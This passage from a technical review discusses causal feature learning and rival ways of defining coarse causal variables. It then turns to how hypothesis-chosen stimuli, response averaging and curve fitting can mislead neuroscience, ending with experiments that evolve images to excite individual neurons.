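The requirement is also too easy to meet when there are many possible outputs. The probabilities after any one input add up to 1, so their average over more than 10 outputs is below 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and 100 outputs in a cell, every average that the definition compares is therefore between 0 and 0.1, and any grouping of the inputs passes. Rescaling the probabilities or putting the outputs into a few bins would avoid this. Huang and colleagues used the ordinary CFL algorithm in their own analyses, not regular partitions.

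Neither kind of approximation helps if the measurements are too coarse. Chalupka and colleagues assume that no micro-state combines states with different effects, and they do not address what happens if one does. A laboratory that records only total cholesterol cannot recover HDL and LDL by partitioning its records, nor can it calculate the resulting error.

### Sorting effects by how common they are

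Even if researchers knew every probability exactly, CFL's rule for outputs would still be stricter than necessary, because it separates recordings whose probabilities always stay in proportion. A small change to the simulated neurons shows how many needless values this can add. (The calculation is a new derivation from the definitions, not a result from the CFL papers.)

Suppose the bottom neurons fire in their irrelevant rhythm 90% of the time instead of half the time, still independently of the image. For simplicity, treat all recordings with the same pattern of pulse and rhythms as one recording. After an image with only a horizontal bar, the probabilities are:

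| Recording | Bottom rhythm 50% of the time | Bottom rhythm 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, with bottom rhythm | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Pulse, without bottom rhythm | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| No response, with bottom rhythm | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| No response, without bottom rhythm | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the middle column, the two recordings with a pulse are equally probable, as they are after every other image, so CFL puts them in one cell. In the last column, their probabilities differ, so CFL has to separate them. CFL also splits the other three responses of the top neurons, so the fundamental effect now has eight values instead of four. The added distinctions concern a rhythm that the image does not influence. The fundamental cause still has four values.

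More irrelevant measurements make this worse. Suppose each of the 50 bottom neurons is independently active in 90% of recordings, and the equipment records only whether each is active. The probability of a recording then depends on how many of these neurons are active, from 0 to 50, so the effect variable has 4 × 51 = 204 values. If each neuron were active half the time, the effect variable would again have four values.

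Chalupka's other illustrations avoid the problem in the same way. In a fictitious study of how colour affects the skin's electrical conductance, the effect is whether conductance is above or below average. He makes all values above the average equally probable, and does the same for all values below it. With a more realistic bell-shaped distribution, the definition would separate common values from rare ones on each side of the average.

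In the shuffled El Niño data, the winds carry no information about the temperatures, so the effect variable should have one state. Yet Chalupka and colleagues report three or four temperature states, along with one true wind state. The temperature states have probabilities of about 0.08, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.27 regardless of the wind, and there are three rather than four if 0.25 and 0.27 are close enough to merge. As the researchers recognize, the algorithm has grouped the temperature maps by how often they occur.

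Their count also adds a smaller confusion by comparing the total probabilities of groups of maps, whereas the definition compares individual maps. Two groups can have the same total even if one contains a few common maps and the other contains many rare ones.

### Grouping by likelihood ratio

The proportional rule, which a minimal sufficient statistic follows, removes the extra values. It merges two outputs when

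P(j₁ | man(i)) = k × P(j₂ | man(i)) for every i, with a single constant k > 0.

The two recordings with a pulse satisfy this condition with k = 9, because 0.72 is nine times 0.08 and the ratio is the same after an image with both bars. Grouping by ratio restores the four values in the simulation, whether there is one irrelevant rhythm or 50 irrelevant neurons, and leaves a single temperature state in the shuffled data.

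Chalupka and colleagues' proof that their effect variable is as coarse as possible points to this rule. They suppose that a coarser variable keeps all the information and merges two recordings that CFL separates. The ratio of those recordings' probabilities then could not depend on the image. They treat this as a contradiction, but there is no contradiction if, for every image, one recording is nine times as likely as the other. The proof therefore shows only that merging recordings whose ratio varies would lose information.

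Equality does have one advantage, since the table P(E | do(C)) and the cell sizes are then enough to recover P(j | man(i)) exactly. With cells defined by ratio, the calculation needs a second factor:

P(j | man(i)) = P(cell of j | do(C(i))) × P(j | cell of j).

For a pulse with the bottom rhythm after a horizontal bar, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor does not depend on the image, so it describes the neurons' own noise, not causation. It makes sense to store it separately, even if that requires one number per recording.

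The regression algorithm would need only a small change, which is to divide each temperature map's distances by their average. A rare map is far from its neighbours under every wind state, and the division would remove most of this difference between rare and common maps. In the shuffled data, all maps would then look roughly alike.

The problem probably does not explain the original El Niño result. No two columns of the published table are proportional, so grouping by ratio would keep all four temperature states separate. Grouping by frequency alone also did not identify El Niño in the shuffled data.

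### Variables for a particular decision

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that no rule based on probabilities alone can find the right level of detail, because the right level depends on what someone wants. In their invented example, a person chooses whether to smoke and which brand. The last column gives the expected utility of each choice, calculated from the utilities that Kinney and Watson assign to every combination of choice and age at death:

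| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729.32 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947.05 |

CFL separates the two brands because their effects differ slightly. It also merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later, because the two are equally probable after each choice. Kinney and Watson consider both results mistakes. The second would remain if CFL grouped outcomes by the ratio of their probabilities, since that ratio is 1 after every choice.

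Their alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning (PCFL), merges two causes if both give the highest possible expected utility or if neither does. Not smoking is best here, so PCFL merges the two brands into "smoking". It merges two outcomes only if they have the same utility whatever the person chose, which keeps early and late death apart. The algorithm starts from observed pairs of cause and outcome, together with the utility of each pair:

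1. Train a model to predict the utility from the cause.
2. Cluster the predictions. Each group becomes one observational state of the cause.
3. Describe each outcome by the utility it would have with each of the observed causes.
4. Cluster these descriptions to get the states of the effect.

The researcher then measures the expected utility of each group of causes by experiment, and merges all the groups whose expected utility is below the highest. Predicting an average is a weakness of CFL's regression method but not of PCFL, because average utility is the quantity PCFL uses.

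Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem. Like the unrestricted version of the original theorem, theirs does not by itself reduce the number of experiments needed, because they hold no partition fixed.

PCFL's rule for causes gives the intuitive answer about smoking only because of the other options on the list. If the person could not give up smoking, Marlboro would be the best option, and PCFL would separate the two brands that Kinney and Watson regard as practically equivalent. If the list included a lethal poison, PCFL would merge it with cigarettes, because both are worse than not smoking. The result is a sound guide to one decision, but a variable that only separates the best option from all the others is not useful for science.

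When Kinney and Watson applied PCFL to the Pacific data, they used an agent that strongly prefers water at about 26°C and considers 24°C and 30°C equally bad. The algorithm found only one distinctive wind pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds associated with El Niño, and they interpret this as the agent's aversion to El Niño. Someone with a different preferred temperature might need different variables for the same ocean.

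Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that such an algorithm only returns the interests someone put into it. They answer that scientific discovery always serves goals. Chalupka partly agrees, since he rejects a single true set of variables and calls macro-variables task-specific. But he defines the task by what scientists choose to measure as input and output, so two scientists who study the same winds and temperatures should find the same variables, even if one hopes for a warm ocean and the other for a cold one.

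CFL's merging of early and late death is also less harmful than it looks. The merged outcome has probability 0.052 for Marlboro smokers. Anyone who knows that CFL merges only equally probable outcomes can halve this to get 0.026 for each, then apply their own utilities. CFL's variables are therefore useful to any agent who cares only about the outcomes, although they don't record that a person may prefer the taste of one brand. PCFL's variables serve a single agent and discard information that another might need.

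Utilities seem more useful for deciding how much error to accept. Only 0.004 of the probability has to move between outcomes to turn one brand's outcome probabilities into the other's. A Marlboro smoker's utilities span 3,100 points, so the health difference between the brands can change her expected utility by at most 0.004 × 3,100 = 12.4 points. The actual difference is 6 points, in favour of the other brand. Giving up smoking would gain her 175 points. She can therefore merge the brands when she studies how smoking affects health, and she knows the largest error this could introduce. A researcher with different stakes could choose a different tolerance for the same table of probabilities.

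### Three other approaches

Three other research programmes also connect detailed measurements with simpler causal variables. They start from different assumptions, and only causal emergence always returns a preferred level of detail:

| Approach | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| CFL | Detailed measurements of an input and an output | One cause and one effect, defined by equal probabilities |
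| Causal representation learning | Hidden variables that generated the measurements | Estimates of those variables, if the data meet certain conditions |
| Causal abstraction | A detailed model, a simple model and a mapping between them | Whether the simple model matches the detailed one, or how closely |
| Causal emergence | A detailed model of how a system's states lead to others | The grouping of states with the most "effective information" |

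### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning treats an image as an effect of hidden variables. The position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp, for example, cause the pixels in a photograph, and the aim is to infer these variables from the pixels. In CFL, the pixels make up the features rather than being caused by them.

The main difficulty is identifiability. A hidden variable is identifiable if any two models that fit unlimited data perfectly must agree about it, apart from harmless differences such as its name or units. Without further assumptions, hidden variables often aren't identifiable. Suppose two independent hidden variables, a and b, follow bell curves with variance 1, and each pixel is a weighted sum of the two. The variables (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model in which they produce the pixels fits every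 possible observation equally well.

Interventions can distinguish the two models. If someone raises the variance of a to 4 and leaves b alone, the variance of both alternative variables changes to 2.5, and the two become correlated. A researcher who knows that the intervention affected only one hidden variable can therefore reject the alternative model. Data from different environments can help in the same way if she knows that only some of the variables differ between environments.

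Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two other methods, which use changes over time. CITRIS uses sequences of observations and requires knowing which variables each intervention targets, while BISCUIT allows unknown interactions as long as they are binary. Both rely on structure that CFL does not assume, but they are meant to find variables that do not depend on which outcome is chosen.

Fu and colleagues' system, QCC-WM, predicts ultrasound video from a series of movements. It groups small regions of the image by their predicted response to the planned movements, then predicts how the groups will change. Its perceptual similarity error was 49% lower than the best competing method's at four steps ahead and 30% lower at sixteen. The researchers say that including actions does not guarantee that the groups correspond to true causal variables. Better video prediction does not show that they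 do, either, because a useful summary of an image need not match the variables that produced it.

Even perfect identification of the hidden variables would not settle how coarse a causal variable should be. Causal representation learning aims to recover a lamp's brightness even if it makes no difference to a neuron, whereas causal feature learning (CFL) ignores brightness in that case. El Niño also fits causal representation learning poorly, because it is a summary of sea temperatures, not a hidden variable that generated them.

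### Checking and learning abstractions

Causal abstraction can test a variable from any source, but a variable can pass without being useful. A simple model with only one state for the cause and one for the effect always passes, because every intervention on the detailed model gives the same result in the simple one. CFL avoids this by requiring that different values of the cause have different effects. Researchers who use abstraction alone must decide which distinctions the simple model should keep.

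More recent methods aim to learn part of the simple model from data. *From Local to Cluster* (Li, 2026) presents L2C, a method that groups variables without being told which belong together. It first finds each variable's direct causes and effects, allowing for hidden common causes, and then infers causal relations between clusters. Li builds on an earlier theorem that each cluster can be represented by at most three variables. One represents the cluster's influence on other clusters, another represents their influence on it, and the third represents hidden common causes. These variables are enough to determine whether the effect of one cluster on another can be calculated in principle.

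L2C groups variables, while CFL groups the states of a variable. L2C might put HDL and LDL cholesterol in one cluster, but it would not add them together. Li defines an intervention on a cluster as setting every variable inside it, so a doctor who intervenes on the cholesterol cluster has to specify both levels. This makes interventions unambiguous, but a cluster of 20 yes-or-no variables keeps all 1,048,576 of its states. To get a small table of effects, someone would still have to merge states by a rule like CFL's.

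### Choosing the most informative grouping

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed causal emergence in 2013, and Hoel developed it further in 2017. They look for the level of description at which causes and effects are most tightly connected, and they measure this by effective information. To calculate it, imagine setting the cause to each of its values equally often. Effective information is the number of bits that the effect then reveals about the cause:

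EI = entropy of the effect overall − average entropy of the effect for each value of the cause.

Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 bit for a fair coin. Hoel says that causation "emerges" at a coarser level if the coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one.

For example, a hypothetical switch has three positions, which produce a spark with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 1. Its effective information is 0.73 bits. Merging the first two positions into one that selects each of them half the time changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 1 and raises the effective information to 0.76 bits. No other grouping gives a higher value, so by Hoel's standard the switch is better described as having two positions.

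Chalupka and colleagues complained in 2016 that Hoel's approach loses the distinction between observing and intervening. That seems unfair, since effective information is defined by setting the cause. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a stronger criticism in 2022, arguing that interventions on Hoel's macro-variables can be ambiguous. The switch has this problem. Someone who sets it to the merged value gets a spark with probability 0 or 0.2, depending on which position she chooses. The 0.1 in the coarse description is an average of the two, like the 0.45 risk in the imagined cholesterol trial. CFL would keep all three positions separate.

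Eberhardt and Lee also objected that setting every value equally often is not part of the system under study. This choice can also make the best level of description depend on a distinction that makes no difference to the effect. Suppose the switch's third position turns out to have two versions, both of which always produce a spark. The detailed description now has four values, with probabilities 0, 0.2, 1 and 1, and its effective information is 0.81 bits. No grouping of the four values scores higher, so merging the first two positions is no longer worthwhile. CFL would merge the two new versions and return the same three states as before.

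## How hypothesis-chosen stimuli can mislead neuroscience

CFL can group only the stimuli researchers showed and the responses they recorded. In most neuroscience experiments, a hypothesis determines both before recording starts.

### Whole faces and parts of faces

The amygdala experiment that Chalupka and colleagues cite is a typical case. People with damage to the amygdala have trouble recognizing emotions in faces, but it was unclear whether its neurons respond to particular features, such as the eyes, or to the face as a whole. Rutishauser and colleagues (2011), in *Single-Unit Responses Selective for Whole Faces in the Human Amygdala*, recorded from over 200 neurons in seven neurosurgical patients. They showed the patients single features and whole faces, which matched the two hypotheses, as well as faces visible only through randomly placed holes called "bubbles".

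About half of the neurons responded to faces or parts of faces, and about 20% responded selectively to the whole face. Oddly, these whole-face neurons responded more to a small part of a face than to an almost complete one. Rutishauser and colleagues suggest that the features of a face may inhibit one another's effect on the neuron.

The bubbles made this finding possible because their random holes produced intermediate images that neither hypothesis singled out. With only whole faces and single features, the researchers might have assumed that the response rises steadily as more of the face appears.

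However, every image in the set, as Chalupka and colleagues describe it, showed a human face or part of one. "Selective for whole faces" therefore means that a neuron responded more to whole faces than to face parts. It might respond just as strongly to a dog. Later recordings do support the existence of face cells in the amygdala. In *Saccade-related neural communication in the human medial temporal lobe*, patients looked freely at images, and 71 of 568 amygdala neurons (12.5%) were selective for human faces, compared with 10 of 306 (3.3%) in the hippocampus. These numbers don't show whether the cells need a whole face to respond.

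Experiments with hypothesis-chosen stimuli can mislead in four ways. The stimulus that drives a neuron best may be missing from the set. The experimenter may credit a feature that merely accompanies the one causing the response. If there are only two or three categories, a graded response can look all-or-nothing. The experimenter also decides in advance how to summarize the response, and that summary may hide what the neurons do.

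### A truck unit without trucks

The first of these errors is hard to catch in a real brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, therefore used a six-layer artificial neural network, where they knew what each output unit had learned to detect. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships, cars and trucks. It classified about 53% of new photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

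The researchers then treated the truck unit as a recorded neuron. In a regression of its response on the class of the image, trucks had a coefficient of 0.55 and explained 61% of the variance. When they left out the truck photographs, the unit appeared to be selective for cars, which had a coefficient of 0.21 and explained 30% of the variance. Both results were highly significant (p < 0.001), so no one could have told from a significance test that trucks were missing. The lower share of explained variance would not have helped much either, because real neurons are noisy and a researcher who had never thought of trucks could easily attribute the other 70% to noise.

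The simulation shows that this error can happen, but not how often it does. Some evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists have traditionally described V1 neurons as detectors of edges and bars at particular orientations. Bae and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues, who imaged large numbers of V1 neurons in awake macaques while showing the animals a much wider range of stimuli. Many neurons near the surface of V1 were highly selective for curves, corners, junctions and other complex patterns. Most of these neurons were also tuned to orientation, so an experimenter who showed only bars would have classified them as ordinary orientation cells.

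Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, describe the underlying problem as circular. An experimenter has to show the best stimulus to learn what an area encodes, but she can't know which stimulus is best until she has shown it. Simple patterns have been informative in V1, but the range of possible stimuli for higher visual areas is far larger.

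The choice of neurons can narrow the evidence further. In slides on V1, Olshausen lists biased sampling and biased stimuli as the first two of five problems with the accepted view. An electrode outside the cells picks up large action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons send, more easily than small ones, so cells with small action potentials rarely enter the data. Olshausen and David Field argued in 2005 that neuroscientists understand V1 less well than they think and should study it with more natural stimuli.

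The two biases can reinforce each other. Suppose an experimenter moves her electrode until she finds a cell that fires when she shows a bar. Every cell in her data will then respond to bars, and the cells that might have contradicted her hypothesis will be missing.

A broader set of stimuli partly solves the problem of the missing stimulus, but it reveals the truck unit only if it includes trucks or something close to them. Methods that search for effective stimuli during the recording depend less on luck. Changing the stimuli cannot reveal a neuron that the electrode could not detect, however.

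### Features that appear together

In another simulation, Bae and colleagues added the logo of one veterinary hospital to the photographs of cats and the logo of another to the photographs of dogs. A network trained on these images distinguished cats from dogs with 78% accuracy, compared with 38% for a network trained on the originals. The researchers added up the contributions along every path from each pixel to the cat and dog units and found that the units were responding mainly to the logos. Someone who overlooked the logos would conclude from the network's accuracy that it had learned what cats and dogs look like.

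Experimenters can't trace every path through a brain, so to learn which feature of a stimulus a neuron responds to, they have to vary the features separately. Pain researchers commonly compare a soft brush stroke with a pinch from forceps, and classify neurons that respond more to the pinch as encoding noxiousness. But brushes and forceps also differ in texture. According to Bae and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that most of the neurons that appeared to encode noxiousness were highly selective for texture and only weakly selective for noxiousness.

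The variable an experimenter chooses can also be correlated with the subject's own judgement. In *Neurons in the human amygdala selective for perceived emotion*, Wang, Tudusciuc and colleagues (2014) recorded 210 neurons from seven patients and found some that encoded the emotion the patient perceived rather than the one in the image. People usually judge clear expressions correctly, so the two emotions are usually the same. Only ambiguous or misjudged faces can separate them, however many clear expressions an experiment shows.

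These errors can arise without a confounder, since the experimenter sets every stimulus. They resemble the case of the vertical bar that seemed to cause a pulse because it often appeared with a horizontal one. Since CFL groups whole images by their effects, it could avoid these errors if the data contained enough images with each combination of features. But if every cat photograph had the logo and no other photograph did, no algorithm could determine from the responses alone whether the cat or the logo mattered.

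### From nine faces to 720 concepts

The third error is central to a dispute about the occipitotemporal cortex, a large region at the back and underside of the brain that helps people recognize what they see. Researchers typically find a "face-selective" area there by showing people faces and objects in a brain scanner and marking the places that respond more to faces. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, call this selective sampling. The higher average response to faces could mean that faces form a separate group with much higher responses than anything else, or that responses vary continuously over all kinds of objects, with faces near the top.

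Ritchie and colleagues reanalysed brain scans from THINGS, a dataset of responses to photographs of many kinds of objects. They looked at a face-selective area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. When they compared nine face concepts with nine object concepts, they found the classic result, a much stronger response to faces. But when they plotted the response to each of the 720 concepts, from strongest to weakest, the distribution had a single peak and a long tail, with no visible boundary between faces and everything else. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included animals and body parts as well as faces.

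Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the area responds to things that matter for social interaction, not to faces as a category. The replot is good evidence that two averages can't reveal the shape of a distribution, but weaker evidence for this interpretation. The nine face concepts make up only about 1% of the plot, so if they alone formed a separate group, noise could easily hide it. Photographs of animals also usually show the animal's face, so a face detector not limited to humans would respond strongly to them too. The responses to body parts are harder to explain this way.

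A brain scan can also show a graded response when the individual neurons' responses are not graded, because a scanner measures the combined activity of very many neurons. If 60% of the neurons in an area responded only to faces and 20% only to hands, the scan would show a moderate response to hands, even though no neuron responded moderately to them. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* similarly found, in five patients, that individual neurons responded about as strongly to faces as to places, but more neurons responded to faces. *Face neurons in human visual cortex* found neurons in another area that were strongly selective for faces over objects but could also respond to scrambled faces and face-like objects. Neither result fits a simple choice between a face module and a continuous scale.

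Single neurons can also have graded responses. *The human amygdala parametrically encodes the intensity of specific facial emotions* reports neurons whose response increased with the degree of fear or happiness in a face. A second group's response mainly decreased as the emotion became more ambiguous. If the researchers had shown only clearly fearful and clearly happy faces, the first group would have looked like fear and happiness detectors. The second group would have responded about equally to both, and might have seemed unrelated to emotion.

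Khosla and Wehbe tried to reduce the role of hypotheses in studying these areas. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. For each of four areas, they trained a neural network from scratch to predict the scans from the photographs, without telling it which objects the photographs contained. They then ran the networks on other images in which people had labelled every pixel, and checked which labels best matched the parts of each image that drove the predicted response.

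The best-matching concept was "heads" for an area known for faces, "person" for an area known for bodies, and "signboards" for an area known for written words. The researchers also trained networks on the whole ventral visual stream, the pathway that contains these areas. Faces, bodies, text and food drove the most measurement points. The researchers found no evidence of points selective for the thousands of other concepts they tested, and suggest that scientists already know the essential categories.

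This supports the hypothesis-driven tradition, which had already identified all of these categories. But the labels are only the best available names, because the method cannot return a concept that nobody labelled. It counts a label as matching if the overlap exceeds 4% of the area that the label and the response cover together. Khosla and Wehbe also trained networks without any images of an area's preferred category, and most of the selectivity remained. They conclude that these areas respond to general visual patterns typical of faces or words, and do not contain machinery reserved for those categories.

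Both groups of researchers accept that some areas reliably respond more to faces than to most other things, and that these areas also carry information about other images. They disagree about what explains this pattern. Ritchie and colleagues note that food-selective areas lie on both sides of the face-selective area and overlap with areas that respond to tools. They suggest that food and tools belong together because people handle both.

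A person's goals can also change the brain's response to a photograph. For example, a dog's friendliness matters more to someone who wants to pet it than to someone jogging past. THINGS and the Natural Scenes Dataset each used a single task, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that the distribution they found could have a different shape under another task. Broader stimuli can therefore correct the impression of a sharp boundary between two categories, but only for the task people performed in the scanner.

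### Choosing how to describe the response

Neuroscientists usually present a stimulus many times and average the responses, because single responses are noisy. But averaging can remove the signal that matters. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. The average over many trials rises steadily during this period and passes 30 spikes per second at 400 milliseconds, although the rate is never 30 on any trial.

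This problem affected research on decisions in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys. In a standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports whether they are moving left or right overall by looking at one of two targets. The average activity of certain LIP neurons rises steadily while the monkey decides. According to the drift-diffusion model, the monkey accumulates noisy evidence and chooses when the total reaches a bound. The average shows the steady part of this process (the drift) but hides the random part (the diffusion), which is supposed to explain why the same motion can lead to different choices and reaction times.

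Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once, so they could combine neurons instead of trials. On single trials, the combined signal wandered up and down, and its variance grew over time roughly as the model predicts. Higher values also went with faster decisions in favour of the corresponding target. Researchers who kept averaging over trials would not have seen the diffusion even with a wider range of stimuli.

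Researchers also choose a mathematical form for the response. To find a neuron's preferred direction of motion, they typically test 8 or 12 directions and fit a smooth curve to the results. In *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation*, Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016) fitted eight types of curve to the responses of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion. By their main criterion, every type fitted nearly every neuron well. The usual bell-shaped Gaussian curve was the best of the eight for only 6–15% of neurons, depending on the condition. The choice of curve also affected conclusions about how attention changes the response.

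Measuring more directions would help here, because 12 points leave wide gaps. But noise also contributed to the problem. When Helmer and colleagues simulated neurons with a known curve and realistic noise, most of the wrong types of curve still fitted well. Repeating the same directions more times would reduce this uncertainty, but adding new kinds of stimuli would not.

Decoders, which predict the stimulus from the neural response, involve a similar choice. Bae and colleagues' network correctly identified only 28% of cat photographs when choosing among ten classes. When they trained a decoder on the network's last hidden layer to answer only "cat" or "not cat", it recognized 82% of the cats. A researcher who knew only the second number might conclude that the layer represented cats clearly. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of options, since guessing succeeds half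 the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. But the 82% also needs to be compared with how often the decoder mistook other things for cats, because a decoder that always answered "cat" would recognize every cat.

A stimulus label that is too coarse can also distort the measured response. Suppose two neurons respond strongly to poodles, and an experimenter treats all photographs of dogs as repetitions of one stimulus. Both neurons will fire more on the trials with poodles. She will interpret this joint increase as shared noise, although it is a response to a difference between the photographs. Bae and colleagues warn that such mistakes can lead to wrong conclusions about how neurons are connected.

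Even screening neurons before analysis can discard relevant ones. *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala* found that about 20.3% of all neurons were selective for facial features such as the eyes or the mouth, but only 14.6% of the neurons that responded to faces were. An experimenter who first discarded every neuron without a face response would therefore lose at least 28% of the feature-selective neurons. If half of all neurons responded to faces, the loss would be about 64%.

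### What a hypothesis added in area LIP

Steinemann and colleagues also give one of the best arguments for hypotheses. Many ways of combining the activity of their LIP neurons revealed the drift-diffusion signal, including principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the main patterns of shared activity without any information about the task. However, the researchers knew from earlier work that some LIP neurons respond to a particular location in the visual field and become active when a monkey is about to look there. They used separate tasks to identify the neurons whose location overlapped with one of the two targets.

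These neurons made up only 9–21% of those recorded in each session, but their simple average tracked the monkey's decision about as well as the best weighted combinations of all the neurons. They also provide most of the signals that LIP sends to the brain areas that start the corresponding eye movement. A smaller group of neurons responded to the direction of the dots about 100 milliseconds earlier and may supply the evidence that the target neurons accumulate.

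Steinemann and colleagues note that without this earlier knowledge, PCA would still have found the signal but would not have shown which neurons carried it. It was very hard to tell from a neuron's weight whether it was one of the target neurons, so a researcher might have concluded that the decision is spread over the whole population.

The argument applies to CFL too. Its effect variable is a function of the whole recording, so CFL could find groups of recordings that correspond to different amounts of evidence. But it would not identify which neurons account for the differences between groups. Someone could inspect the classifier that CFL trains on these groups, but the uninformative weights in LIP suggest this might not help.

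The imagined researcher is also at a disadvantage because she does not run the separate tasks. If she had varied the positions of the targets widely, a data-driven method might have revealed that some neurons respond to particular locations. In that sense, she lacks the right data as well as a hypothesis. But she could vary endless things, and she would need some reason to choose the position of the targets. Steinemann and colleagues recommend using the results of data-driven methods to form hypotheses about individual neurons, then testing these hypotheses in further experiments.

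### The case for artificial stimuli

Using photographs of natural scenes to broaden a narrow set of stimuli brings back the problem of correlated features. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) explains why this matters for reverse correlation, a popular method in which an experimenter shows many random patterns and averages those that came just before a spike. If the pixels vary independently, the average shows which of them affect the neuron.

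In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose a neuron responds only to pixel A, but the brightnesses of A and its neighbour B have a correlation of 0.9. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, the average of the photographs that make the neuron fire will show B with 90% of the strength of A, although B has no effect on the neuron. An analyst can correct for this if the neuron works in a simple, known way. Otherwise, she has to assume a model of the neuron, which is what she wanted to learn.

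Correlations between features also make natural images an inefficient way to estimate each feature's effect. If half the photographs in a collection contain a face, and shoulders are visible in 99% of those and 1% of the others, faces and shoulders have a correlation of r = 0.98. In a linear regression that includes both features, this correlation makes the variance of each estimated effect about 25 times as large (1/(1 − r²)). An experimenter who instead showed faces alone, shoulders alone, both and neither equally often could reach the same precision with about a twenty-fifth as many images. The regression also separates the two effects only if the analyst thought to include shoulders.

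Rust and Movshon support their case with the history of V1 models. An early standard model described each neuron as one or two filters that respond to a particular pattern. Researchers later added more filters, adjustments for brightness and contrast, adaptation to earlier stimuli, suppression by the surroundings and a more realistic account of how neurons produce spikes. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers discovered all of these additions with artificial rather than natural stimuli. They argue that the early model's failures on natural scenes may simply be due to the lack of these mechanisms.

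This record is impressive but not a fair comparison, because most experiments on V1 had used artificial stimuli. In the same issue, Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, note that a growing number of researchers doubted whether simple stimuli alone were enough. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, provide some evidence for this doubt. They measured how sensitive V1 neurons were to the same visual features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells, a major type of V1 neuron, were markedly more sensitive to the features in natural images. The difference came from how the components of natural images line up with one another, not from how much contrast the images contain at each scale.

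An experimenter who used only random patterns would therefore have underestimated these neurons' sensitivity. It is less clear whether the effect requires a new mechanism. Rust and Movshon point out that nobody could yet fit all the known mechanisms to a single neuron at once, so when a model failed to predict a neuron's responses to natural scenes, nobody could tell whether an unknown mechanism was responsible.

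Rust and Movshon also accept natural stimuli for testing a finished model, which should predict the responses to any image, and for exploring higher areas of the brain, where neurons have complex properties and their circuits are unknown. In those areas, they write, such methods "may be the best or even the only way to begin". This covers much of what Chalupka and colleagues propose, since the amygdala is far less well understood than V1. The remaining disagreement is about the next step. Rust and Movshon treat a group of effective images as a source of hypotheses, and think the experimenter still has to build artificial images that separate the features the group has in common.

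## Neuroscience experiments that search for the relevant stimuli

Rust and Movshon would use a group of effective images as a source of hypotheses, but researchers must first find those images. Neuroscientists have developed three systematic ways to search for them: breeding images using a neuron's responses, calculating an image from a model of the neuron, and recording responses to thousands of photographs, then breaking those responses down into a few patterns. All three have produced results from real brains, but each still requires the researcher to make some choices in advance.

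### Breeding images for a neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that excite neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys. IT is a late stage of the visual pathway, where some neurons respond to complex shapes such as hands and faces. The researchers used an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers (the image's code) into a colour picture. They combined it with a genetic algorithm, which imitates selective breeding:

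1. Start with 40 codes that produce random grey textures.
2. Show each image for 100 milliseconds while the monkey looks at a fixed point. Count the neuron's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and subtract its background activity.
3. Keep the ten codes with the highest scores.
4. Make 30 new codes by combining the numbers of successful codes and changing some of them at random.
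5. Repeat with the new set of 40 for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments on six monkeys. In 45 of them, the neurons' response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the generations, and the average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, shown throughout, stayed stable or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference picture, and in 24 of those the response to the synthetic image was stronger.

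When a search keeps the highest of up to 10,000 noisy scores, those scores may be high partly by chance. The result for a neuron the researchers call Ri-10 is more convincing because they repeated the measurement. Two days after the search, they measured the neuron's responses to the best image from each generation and to 2,550 natural images, presenting each image 10 to 12 times. The images from later generations still produced larger responses. These images contained a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots, and separate searches on other days ended with similar images. Among the natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys.

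The method also works where the answer is known. In V1, the stripes in the evolved images mostly matched the orientation that each site preferred in a separate test. For units in an artificial neural network, the evolved images often activated the unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later evaluated the method more extensively on artificial units, because that many experiments would be impractical with real neurons.

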